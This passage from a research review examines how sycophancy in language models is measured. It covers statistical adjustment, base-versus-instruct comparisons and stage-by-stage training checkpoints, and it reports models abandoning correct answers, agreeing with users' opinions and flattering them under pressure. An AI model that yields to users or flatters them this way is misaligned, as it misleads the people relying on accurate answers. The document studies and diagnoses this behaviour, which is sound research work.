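Neither argument is very strong. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.44 in 12 independent models runs from −0.81 to 0.18, and Shah and colleagues' one-sided permutation test gave p = 0.071. They put the chance of 12 negative leave-one-out results at under 1 in 1,000, but that treats the results as independent. Any two share 10 of their 11 models, so they would almost always have the same sign. Early visual areas were also one of six brain regions tested. Shah and colleagues had a reason to expect the effect there, but similarity to those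 areas varied more between models than similarity to the other regions did, which by itself makes a correlation easier to detect.

The models are also related. Seven of the 12 use some version of the same image encoder, SigLIP. Two models from the LFM-2 family, with about 1.6 and 8 billion parameters, have identical sycophancy rates at every stage of the test, so the second adds little evidence. A third, unrelated model agreed with the same share of claims in the first round as those two (80.7%), which suggests that some of these answers may depend more on the wording of the test than on the image.

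The results table has three pairs of models, each pair from a single family, and they do not clearly support the idea that models more similar to the early visual areas are less sycophantic. Of the two SmolVLM models, the more similar one was far less sycophantic (3.7% against 98.6%). Of the two Qwen models, the more similar one was more sycophantic, accepting 73.1% of the false claims against 8.5%. The LFM-2 models differed in similarity but not in sycophancy.

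Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the design is correlational. They argue that a general difference in quality would affect all brain regions. As they propose, the right next step is to train an encoder to be more brain-like and measure sycophancy again. They also suggest that the language part of the LFM-2 models is too compliant. The same explanation could apply to every model in the study, because the brain measurements cover only the encoder and nobody measured how each developer trained the rest.

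The effect of model size on sycophancy also differs between sets of models. Among this study's 12 models, the rank correlation between size and sycophancy, calculated from the published rates, is about +0.2, and the largest model is the most sycophantic. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 in another set of small vision-language models.

### What statistical adjustment can do

The simplest adjustment is regression. For the six invented models, a regression of flip rate on both capability and sophistication correctly gives sophistication a coefficient of zero. Regression compares models as if they had equal capability, even if few of them do.

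Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge using ranks. They ranked the models on a safety score, an outcome and general knowledge, subtracted from the first two sets of ranks whatever a straight-line fit to the general knowledge ranks predicted, and correlated what remained. This kind of adjustment takes little work and would improve most comparisons of sycophancy. If a strong correlation disappears after adjustment, it was probably not evidence of better alignment training. But with about 20 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of around 0.62 or more, so they could easily miss a real but moderate effect.

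Regression also needs a good measure of capability. Suppose benchmarks score the six models at 55, 60, 55, 75, 75 and 90, when their true capabilities are 50, 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90. No score is off by more than five points. After adjusting for these scores, sophistication still appears to have a benefit of about 7 points per level. The regression removes only the part of capability that the benchmarks capture, and attributes some of the rest to sophistication. If a factor is missing altogether, such as a hidden system prompt, regression can remove its influence only to the extent that it correlates with the factors that are included.

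Family fixed effects control for some of these missing factors. The researcher subtracts each developer's average from its models' scores, leaving only differences between models from the same developer. This removes the effect of anything constant within a developer, such as its general standards or a system prompt it always uses. When Wang and colleagues calculated correlations within developers, those between capability and the two safety outcomes varied in sign and averaged −0.14 and 0.26.

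Company fixed effects leave little usable data because they rely on comparisons between models from the same company. In PARROT, Anthropic and DeepSeek have one model each and would contribute nothing. The two Grok entries share the same weights, and the three Qwen models are different sizes of one generation. Any evidence about sophistication would come almost entirely from eight OpenAI models and seven Google models. Within each company, the newest post-training still tends to go with the newest base model, so fixed effects don't remove the main confound.

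A causal model makes the assumptions explicit. The researcher draws an arrow from each factor to everything it influences, for example from a developer's budget to both its base model and its post-training, and from each of those to the flip rate. The diagram then shows which factors to adjust for and which to leave alone. Large public leaderboards are the best place to try this. Desai and colleagues mention the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which has 4,576 models. Many of its entries are variants of the same few base models, so researchers can hold the base model constant. But none of its six benchmarks tests sycophancy, and researchers can't confirm most of the arrows from the data, so two researchers with different diagrams can get different answers from the same data.

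Suppose now that post-training does work in the invented models, and that each level of sophistication adds 15 points of capability. If the base models started at 35, 45, 30, 40, 35 and 45, their final capabilities are the same as before, and so are their flip rates. Each level lowers the flip rate by 15 points by making the model more capable. Yet a regression that adjusts for final capability still gives sophistication a coefficient of zero, because the adjustment removes the effect that training has through capability.

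This worry is realistic because post-training often raises accuracy, and De Marez and colleagues found that it protects answers mainly by making models prefer them more strongly to begin with. Adjusting for a finished model's accuracy or confidence could therefore hide a real benefit, while not adjusting could credit post-training with the strengths of the base model. In the example, adjusting for each base model's capability *before* post-training would distinguish the two stories, giving an effect of zero in the first and 15 points per level in the second. Developers of closed models rarely publish that capability, but for many open models anyone can download the base model and measure it.

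## Comparing base and instruct models of the same family

An open base model and the instruct model that its developer made from it share an architecture, a size and a pretraining run. None of these can explain a difference between their flip rates if the released base model is the checkpoint from which post-training started. If F(*b*, *r*) is again the flip rate after applying recipe *r* to base model *b*, the comparison gives F(*b*, *r*) − F(*b*, no recipe), and outsiders can measure both terms.

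A difference in flip rate between a base model and its instruct version reflects the combined effect of every stage of post-training, including learning a chat format and any new facts the model may have picked up. The comparison can't separate these effects. It also compares post-training with no post-training at all, whereas the claim about alignment sophistication compares a better post-training recipe with a worse one.

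### More robust, but reliably so only in larger models

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 checkpoints, including 23 base–instruct pairs, from six families (OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2). The checkpoints range from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong one, and the researchers tried 13 additions to the prompt. Five were the controls that named no answer, and the other eight endorsed the wrong answer. Averaged over all the models, the flip rate was 55% when an expert endorsed the wrong answer, 46% when a random person did and 21% when a majority did. It was 17% when the user was very unsure of the wrong answer, 47% when the user was very sure of it, and 33% when the prompt offered a reward for giving the wrong answer.

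The researchers then took each model's highest flip rate under any of these additions. By this measure, the instruct model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had at most 4 billion parameters, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. The instruct models' advantage was statistically reliable above the median size of 7 billion parameters, but there was no reliable difference below it. Post-training could also make small models much less robust. Among the smaller pairs, the instruct model's highest flip rate was typically 42 points above the base model's where it did worse, and 9 points below where it did better.

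A second analysis used only questions on which both members of a pair preferred the correct answer before any pressure. On these questions, the flip rate was 23.3% for base models and 16.3% for instruct models. Instruct models had larger margins, by a median of 10.75 units of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by more than 46,000. The raw push was also larger in instruct models, by 2.67 units, but the normalized push did not detectably differ. Post-training therefore made these models prefer the correct answer much more strongly, but did not detectably reduce the effect of pressure on them.

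The large gain in margin lowered the flip rate by only seven points because most of the gain went to answers that were already safe, while flips depend on the answers near the threshold. This is clearest for bribery, where the instruct model kept 327 answers that the base model gave up, but gave up 301 that the base model kept, so the flip rate fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6.3 points for endorsements by others and by 9.1 points for the user's own stated belief.

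Part of the gain in margin may come from the prompt format, because the base models received plain text and the instruct models received their chat format. Yao and colleagues ran each model in both formats. Mistral Instruct's typical margin over the second-best answer was 5 to 8 units in plain text and 14 to 16 in chat. Qwen2.5 Instruct's margin also grew in chat, but by less. The format made little difference for the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, so their larger margins must come from the weights.

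In the smallest instruct models, with up to 2 billion parameters, De Marez and colleagues found only a modest gain in margin and a larger push even after normalization. This helps explain why post-training sometimes made these models less robust. Someone choosing a small model can't assume that the instruct version is more robust and would have to test both.

### Many observations, but only 23 pairs

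Resampling the 87 questions while keeping the same 23 model pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the seven-point reduction, so these pairs would very probably show a benefit on other questions of this kind. Resampling the model pairs instead tests whether the benefit would hold for pairs outside the study, and in that analysis the average reduction was not reliably different from zero.

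An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose post-training lowers the flip rate by exactly 20 points in 17 pairs and raises it by exactly 30 points in the other 6. We then know precisely that the average for these pairs is a reduction of 7 points. But the pairs differ so much that the 95% interval for the average across pairs in general runs from a reduction of 17 points to an increase of 3. Testing more pairs would narrow this interval, but asking each model more questions would not.

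The 23 pairs amount to fewer than 23 independent cases because they come from only six families. The pooled flip rates also probably give more weight to the larger models, which are the ones that post-training helped. Each pair contributed an average of about 156 combinations of a question and a wrong answer, and models that know more answers, mostly the larger ones, would contribute more.

Two results did hold when De Marez and colleagues also resampled the pairs. Instruct models had the higher margin under pressure in 83% of comparisons, and they flipped less when the user stated a belief.

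### A study with the opposite result

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares one base–instruct pair from each of five model families and concludes that susceptibility to misleading cues comes largely from post-training. It uses seven kinds of cue. In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer. The others are an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer, a true but irrelevant fact that points towards it, worked examples with wrong labels, two sets of worked examples with a misleading pattern, and a fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong answer. Only the first is sycophancy in the ordinary sense. The rest test whether a model follows whatever the prompt contains.

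Four of the five base models flipped on only 0.2% to 4% as many cases as their instruct versions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 11 cases and the instruct version on 5,953. These percentages compare counts, and the base models had far fewer cases in which they could flip, so the next table gives flip rates calculated from the published counts. A usable case is one where the model answered correctly without the cue and then, with the cue, either kept that answer or switched to the wrong answer the cue favoured.

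| Model | Usable cases, base | Usable cases, instruct | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, instruct | User suggestion only, base | User suggestion only, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | 12,686 | 0.3% | 47% | 0.5% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 16,458 | 1.6% | 32% | 1.8% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 11,290 | 6.6% | 50% | 8.4% | 37% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,707 | 11,046 | 7.6% | 65% | 7.2% | 43% |
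| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 | 15,583 | 54% | 24% | 25% | 13% |

The gap is smaller when expressed as rates, but it is still very large in the first four families. It is reversed in Qwen2.5, whose base model flipped more than twice as often as its instruct model.

### Testing the possible reasons for the disagreement

Model size can't explain why the two studies disagree. Gupta and colleagues' models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and De Marez and colleagues found that post-training usually helped models of about that size and larger.

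The choice of cues cannot explain the difference either. The last two columns of the table cover only cases where the user suggested an answer, a cue close to the stated beliefs that De Marez and colleagues used. In those cases, the same four base models still flipped far less often than their instruct versions.

The way each study selected its questions looks more important. De Marez and colleagues required a model to answer correctly in free-form attempts as well, and they averaged over both orders of the options. Gupta and colleagues required only that the correct letter rank highest once. A model that always answers A would pass this filter on about a quarter of four-option questions and then never change its answer, so it would look perfectly robust even though its answers don't depend on the question.

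The published counts don't show whether this happened, but they suggest that the base models rarely answered. Gemma's instruct model had 16,458 usable cases, so there were at least that many in total. Guessing among four options would give about 4,100 correct answers, and the first four base models each had fewer usable cases than that. The comparison is rough because the counts leave out cases where the model moved to a third answer. Gupta and colleagues also note that most of the base models rarely gave a readable letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument. OLMo 2's base model had no usable cases for that cue.

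These base models can answer many of the questions correctly. When Yao and colleagues ended the prompt with "Answer:" and compared only the available answer letters, the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B both scored 58% on MMLU. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% and the instruct version scored 67%. In Gupta and colleagues' data for MMLU questions with a user suggestion, Llama's base model had 159 usable cases and its instruct model had 971.

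The prompt format is therefore the most likely source of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same text, asked for a single letter, and compared the probabilities of the letters A to P as the next token. But a base model may continue the text without answering. A and I are also English words, so a high probability for either one may not indicate an answer.

Yao and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tested four of the same five pairs with similar user suggestions, and in a single turn the firmer post-trained models flipped less than their base versions, as in De Marez and colleagues' study. When Yao and colleagues put base models into the chat format but kept "Answer:" at the end, no suggestion's push changed by more than 1.3 units. The problem therefore seems to be the lack of a clear place for the answer, rather than the chat format alone.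 This is still a conjecture, because nobody has rerun Gupta and colleagues' prompts with "Answer:" added. A rerun should also report how much of the total probability falls on the answer letters, since a low share would show that the model isn't answering.

### The Qwen exception

The format could also explain why Qwen2.5 looks different. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models mathematics questions with no special formatting. The Qwen2.5 models always responded with an answer, while Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often when given a suitable template. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Qwen's base model had about two thirds as many usable cases as its instruct model, a much higher share than in the other families. So the only base model that clearly managed the format was also the only one that flipped more than its instruct version,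 which is the direction we would expect from the other two studies.

Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen's pretraining data may have made its base model behave like an assistant. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers used earlier instruct models to filter and balance the pretraining data and to generate some of it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the closely related Qwen2.5-Math models saw questions and answers joined together in pretraining. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) similarly proposes that the base models can follow instructions because they were trained on question–answer pairs written by instruct models. Both explanations are hypotheses, and Gupta and colleagues say that their comparison can't test whether pretraining data made the base model behave like an assistant.

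The two explanations are compatible, because such data could have taught Qwen to answer in this format. It is less clear that the data made Qwen unusually deferential. Yao and colleagues report that, with an answer slot in the prompt, a plain suggestion from the user moved Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 units and Llama 3.1 models by 2 to 4. Settling the question would take two pretraining runs that differ only in whether they include this data.

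### Kinds of pressure where post-training does seem to hurt

Gupta and colleagues may still be right about other kinds of pressure. Yao and colleagues also let models answer first and then had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Released instruct models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of its least firm ones. So post-training that makes a model more robust to a claim in the question can also make it less robust to a later objection.

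Comparisons between base and instruct models also depend on whether misinformation is presented as coming from the user or the assistant. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared four instruct models with their base versions. All four base models were most susceptible to misinformation that appeared to come from the assistant. After instruction tuning, three of the four were more susceptible when it came from the user. A study that tested only one of these roles could conclude that post-training had made models more or less susceptible overall, when part of the change was in which role's claims they accepted.

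### Directions inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for susceptibility in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. For each kind of cue, they recorded the activations at the last token of every prompt, then subtracted the average for prompts where the model resisted from the average for prompts where it flipped. The difference gives a direction. If flipped prompts averaged (3, 1) on two of these numbers and resisted prompts averaged (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and a new prompt with a high first number would look like a likely flip.

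The researchers tested this on a dataset they had not used to calculate the direction. A random prompt on which the model flipped scored higher than a random one on which it resisted 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. So the activations contain a signal that predicts flips on new questions, though it may not cause them.

To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model was answering, which is called steering. They chose a strength at which at least 90% of the answers that had survived the cue stayed correct. Steering restored the correct answer in 7% of flipped cases for Llama and 20% for Qwen, with the other families in between. A random direction of the same strength restored less than 5%. Changing activity along the direction therefore changes answers, and the effect isn't just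 a result of disturbing the model. But at least 80% of the flips remained, so a single direction at this strength accounts for only part of the behaviour.

Different cues also had different directions. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fabricated earlier answer had a similarity between −0.25 and 0.40, depending on the model family. As with agreement and praise, reducing the effect of one may do little to reduce the effect of the other.

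### Was the direction there before post-training?

Most of the base models flipped too rarely for Gupta and colleagues to calculate a direction in the same way. Instead, they gave each base model the prompts on which the instruct model had flipped or resisted, and checked whether the base model's activations separated the two groups. Because some questions are harder than others, they repeated the test without the cue and measured the difference. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue improved the separation by only 1 to 9 percentage points. In instruct models the separation was 20 to 31 points better than chance, so they concluded that post-training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold.

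That comparison uses different baselines, because they subtracted the result without the cue for base models but only chance for instruct models. Of the cues they tested, the user's suggestion is the closest to sycophancy. With that cue, the base models' activations separated the groups 70% of the time, compared with 54% without it and 83% for instruct models with it. The base models therefore already carried a fairly clear signal on this cue.

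The borrowed labels are a bigger problem. They record where the *instruct* model flipped, and a base model could be just as susceptible on different questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that models often differ in this way. They measured how much each of 240 moral scenarios made a model yield. In the six released models they examined most closely, after they accounted for the released model's answers without pressure, the base model's results reduced the error in predicting which scenarios would make the released model yield by at most 15%. Finding only a weak signal for the instruct model's flips in a base model is therefore weak evidence that the base model has no susceptibility of its own.

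In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing each model on questions where it had changed its answer. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They replaced each head's output on a prompt containing a false claim with its output on the same prompt without the claim, and measured how much this restored the original answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base and instruct models shared seven of their ten early heads with the largest effects. The instruct model's top ten each restored 11.6% of the original preference on average, and the same heads restored 5.1% in the base model. Later heads, which retrieve the answer, had almost identical effects in both models.

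In this family, then, post-training roughly doubled the effect of a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also describes post-training as tuning an existing mechanism. To get this result, Chen and colleagues had to end the prompt with "The answer is (" and replace "I believe the answer is" with a flat assertion, because "I" has no fixed referent for a base model. Llama's base model flipped often enough for this analysis, which is another sign that the 11 flips in Gupta and colleagues' data understate its susceptibility.

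None of these experiments shows which part of post-training strengthened the signal. Steering and setting weights to zero both change a finished model, so they can show what produces an error but not which part of post-training was responsible.

### What a matched pair leaves open

Some base models have already had some assistant training, because developers increasingly add instructions and answers towards the end of pretraining. This makes them imperfect controls for measuring the effects of post-training. Huang and Cai tested OLMo 3 7B by giving it a first verdict on each scenario and measuring how much more often it abandoned that verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user made a neutral remark. The difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps of such data entering the mix. Other data changed at the same time, so this doesn't prove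 that the instructions were responsible. But a comparison that starts from the finished base model would miss this rise and measure only the changes that came afterwards.

The effect of post-training also varies in size and direction. Across 29 model lineages, Huang and Cai found that the same measure typically changed by 11 points between the base and the released model, rising in some and falling in others. They counted wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so a decrease isn't always an improvement.

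Models trained from the same base model can give very different results. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Hermes 3, made by another developer, both start from Llama 3.1 8B. In one scenario, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. When the user stated an opposing opinion, the probability that the model would abandon its first verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. This is a single scenario, picked as an illustration, but pretraining and size can't explain the contrast. The two models' post-training differs in too many ways to tell which part of it is responsible.

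## Following a model through its training stages

A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training, along with most of the data and settings they used. Research on sycophancy relies mainly on the OLMo models, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Researchers can give the same test to the base model, the SFT checkpoint, the preference-trained checkpoint and the final assistant. The difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is the effect of the stage between them on that model, so researchers can attribute changes to individual stages rather than to post-training as a whole. Tülu 3 is slightly less open than the others because it starts from Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data Meta has not published.

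### The dispute over where sycophancy starts

Yao and colleagues recount a disagreement that began in 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more, and found that instruction tuning increased it. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez and colleagues' opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found hardly any sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

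Sharma and colleagues, also in 2023, pointed to human preferences as a source of sycophancy. In a set of comparisons Anthropic had collected, matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Human preferences became the usual explanation, although *Don't Blame The Preferences* notes that later papers often repeat it without testing earlier stages. Preference training on biased data could teach a model sycophancy, but the bias doesn't show how sycophantic the model was before that training.

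### Deference in the prompt and capitulation in conversation

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Only two of the lineages, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, include SFT and DPO checkpoints. The other three (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) each have only a base model and a released model.

The researchers placed claims in the prompt and ranked different speakers and wordings by how far each pushed the model towards the option the claim named. They then picked ten pairs of claims to compare, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or one that a user insists on and one that a professor merely states. They tested each pair on four question sets with five pairs of base and released models. In 196 of the 200 resulting cases, the same claim had more influence on both the base model and the released one.

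This is good evidence that deference to a claim in the prompt starts in pretraining, but the count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Three of the ten comparisons set an endorsement against a bare mention of the option, and any model should rank the endorsement higher. The count also ignores the size of the differences. In base models, the effects of the strongest and weakest claims differed by only one or two units of log-odds. Post-training made this gap several times larger in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the Llama lineage. None of the base models clearly discounted the unreliable stranger's claim, which moved them about as much as a bare mention. The ranking can also depend on format. When the researchers labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" for OLMo 2's base model, the professor's claim overtook the user's.

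Base models mostly kept their answers when faced with an objection that gave no reasons. They almost never gave way on the 20% of questions where they were firmest, while released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces this tendency to give way and that it is already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

There is little evidence for the second half of that conclusion. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter once the user objected, so it can't serve as a starting point for comparison. Tülu 3 is the only lineage with both a usable base model and an SFT checkpoint. Its SFT checkpoint gave in more often than any other checkpoint in the lineage, and DPO made the model less likely to give in. In OLMo 2, the rate of giving in instead rose from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to the final model.

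Base models also changed their answers more often when the objection named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half of the questions, regardless of how firm its first answer had been. Most post-trained models switched more often, and every post-trained OLMo 2 checkpoint gave up all of its firmest answers. The same sentence changed post-trained models' answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they knew when it came as a reply, and on 12% to 52% when it came before the question.

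Yao and colleagues suggest that the older studies disagreed because they measured different behaviours, with Perez and Wei testing responses to opinions stated in the prompt and others testing responses to objections in conversation. This explains part of the disagreement, but not why nostalgebraist got a different result from Perez and colleagues, since both used the same kind of opinion test. The more obvious difference between those two studies is their base models.

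Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages and found that, in most lineages, models already yielded in conversation before post-training. K2-Horizon 3.7B did so at its first public pretraining checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT. An opposing opinion increased how often it abandoned its verdict by 10 percentage points before SFT and by 27 after. One reason these results conflict with those of Yao and colleagues may be that Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and a base model may defend an answer it would have given anyway more firmly than one written for it. They also used moral questions and counted corrections of wrong verdicts as yielding.

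### Three pipelines and three tests

*Don't Blame The Preferences* is the broadest stage-by-stage comparison so far. The researchers ran three existing tests on every released checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The table gives the scores for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a higher score always means more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
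| *SycEval*, correct answers abandoned | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| *SycEval*, correct answers abandoned | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreement with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agreement with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| *ELEPHANT*, average of four advice scores | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
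| *ELEPHANT*, average of four advice scores | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The paper argues that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

Three of those four increases belong to OLMo 3, whose score rose at DPO on every test. The fourth and largest is Tülu 3's 7.2-point rise on opinions, and SmolLM3 has none. "Four of nine" therefore mostly reflects a difference between recipes and is not an estimate of the chance that preference training makes a given model more sycophantic.

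The count also depends on how the researchers average the *ELEPHANT* scores. They report seven rates for validation, indirectness and framing but average only four of them. With all seven included, Tülu 3's average rises by 1.5 points at DPO instead of falling by 0.8, and the count becomes five of nine. Even OLMo 3's rise combines increases and decreases in individual rates. On posts where an online community had blamed the writer, DPO raised the share of replies that validated the writer from 74% to 88% and the share that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84%, but lowered the share that accepted the writer's framing from 88% to 71%.

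*SycEval* combines mathematics and medical questions in its overall rate, but the rates for the two subjects often moved in opposite directions. In OLMo 3, the rate on mathematics rose from 47% after SFT to 54% after DPO and 61% after RLVR, while the rate on medicine fell from 87% to 82% and stayed there. Tülu 3's SFT stage lowered the rate on mathematics from 55% to 28% and raised the rate on medicine from 61% to 80%.

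The overall fall at that stage, from 59% to 51%, partly reflects a change in the mix of questions. The test counts only questions that a checkpoint first answered correctly, and the SFT checkpoint solved relatively more of the mathematics. The published rates imply that mathematics made up about a third of the base model's cases and 55% of the SFT checkpoint's. With the base model's mix, the SFT checkpoint would have scored 62%, slightly worse than the base model's 59%.

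The base models' scores are the least reliable. In half of the *SycEval* exchanges, the rebuttal came after the model's answer, and for base models the researchers ended these prompts with the words "Revised Answer:". That label implies that the answer should change. The post-trained models received the conversation in their chat format, without the label. On the *ELEPHANT* questions, only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation, and the averages in the table use only those. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict on who was at fault in a conflict, base models gave nearly the same verdict whatever the story. OLMo 3's base model almost always cleared the writer and SmolLM3's almost never did, which would make one look extremely sycophantic and the other not at all. Comparisons between SFT and later checkpoints are more reliable because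 all of those models can hold a conversation.

### A share of the score is not a share of the cause

The 92% figure is the ratio of two scores, so it doesn't show that SFT caused 92% of the sycophancy. A model can have a high score for reasons unrelated to its latest stage of training. By the same calculation, OLMo 3's base model has 115% of the final model's *SycEval* score. SFT lowered the base model's score by 18 points, yet the SFT checkpoint's score is still 95% of the score after DPO.

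Scores on the opinion test are better measured from the neutral score of 50% than from zero. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint has 85% of the final model's raw score but only 68% of its excess over 50%. Even that 68% includes agreement already present in the base model, so the change at each stage is more informative. OLMo 3's score rose by 21.9 points between the base and final models. SFT contributed 8.0 points, DPO 2.2 and RLVR 11.7, so more than half of the increase came after preference training. In Tülu 3, SFT contributed 12.7 points, DPO 7.2 and RLVR 1.5.

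Nobody has explained the rise at RLVR. It isn't obvious why rewarding checkable answers would make a model adopt its user's politics. The published data for this stage contain prompts and rewards but no model answers, so outsiders can't look for the cause there.

Adding up the changes doesn't show how much of the total each stage caused either, because a stage's effect depends on what came before it. Suppose a base model agrees with users 50% of the time, SFT alone would raise this to 90%, preference training alone would do the same, and doing both would still leave it at 90%. Whichever stage comes first will appear to cause the whole increase. If SFT comes first, preference training will look harmless, although it would have produced the same increase by itself.

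Something like this may have happened in SmolLM3. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 96% during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that the developers used to teach reasoning. Agreement fell to 92% after SFT and stayed there after preference training. It had little room to rise by then, so this result is weak evidence about how preference training affects a model that agrees less often.

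Post-training also evidently changes which questions a model yields on, even where it barely changes the average. Huang and Cai could predict little from base models about which moral scenarios would make the released model yield. Later checkpoints predicted this much better, although the DPO checkpoint has an advantage because little training separates it from the final model. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, using the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the prediction error left after accounting for answers without pressure, and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85%, while using a different assistant trained from the same base model removed 19%.

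### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also examines the training data. For each final model, the researchers calculated a sycophancy direction as the average difference between the model's activations on the answer that agreed with the user and on the one that didn't, across 450 opinion questions. They then measured how far the activations for each training example lay along that direction.

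SFT and preference data had similar average scores. Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and the two were equal in SmolLM3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT, and in all three families the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. According to the paper, this means models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT, though the scores are suggestive and cannot establish a cause.

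That caution is justified because the direction may partly capture something other than sycophancy. OLMo 3's three highest-scoring datasets consist of mathematics and programming exercises. A typical example from the top dataset asks about a beef farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cattle to check a news report. The answer begins by calculating averages and doesn't flatter or agree with anyone. The researchers notice that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words.

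The direction also did poorly for OLMo 3 in the researchers' own check. They added it to each model's activations and had another model rate the replies to 20 prompts for sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating rose by 27 points in SmolLM3 and by 20 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. Subtracting the direction lowered OLMo 3's rating by 11 points, so it has some connection with sycophancy in that model, but this is a weak basis for ranking 54 datasets.

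Average scores are also a poor way to judge preference training, because DPO learns from the difference between the better and the worse answer. The answers marked as better scored slightly higher than the others in all three families. If the direction does represent sycophancy, preference training rewarded it, even if the average answer looked ordinary.

A low score also doesn't rule out that a dataset teaches sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched OLMo 3's preference data with language-model judges and several refined probes, which are detectors that read a model's activations. It found very little sign of sycophancy, although training on these data makes the model abandon far more correct answers. Removing 30,000 pairs that one probe had flagged reduced this behaviour only slightly more than the baselines did.

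### Which stage made OLMo 3 sycophantic?

Researchers have now run enough different tests on OLMo 3 7B to try to answer this question for a single model. The next table lists the largest increase on each test among the stages it covered.

| Test | Stage with the largest increase | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdicts abandoned for the user's opinion, beyond a neutral remark (Huang and Cai) | Mid-training, before the release of the base model | 24 to 59 points |
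| *ELEPHANT* (*Don't Blame The Preferences*) | SFT | 53% to 84% |
| Correct factual answers abandoned when the user objects (Blank and colleagues) | DPO | 12% to 32% |
| Agreement with the user's opinion (*Don't Blame The Preferences*) | RLVR | 82% to 94% |
| *SycEval* (*Don't Blame The Preferences*) | RLVR, though the base model had the highest score | 64% to 68% |

Every stage after the first part of pretraining is the main cause of sycophancy on at least one test. These results are compatible because the tests measure different behaviours, but someone who had seen only one of them could easily blame the wrong stage. A developer worried about factual errors should look first at the preference data, while one worried about political flattery would find more to investigate in the reinforcement learning.

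A single stage can reduce one kind of sycophancy while increasing another. Mid-training raised SmolLM3's agreement with opinions to 96% but cut its *SycEval* rate from 66% to 25%. SFT then raised the *SycEval* rate to 53%.

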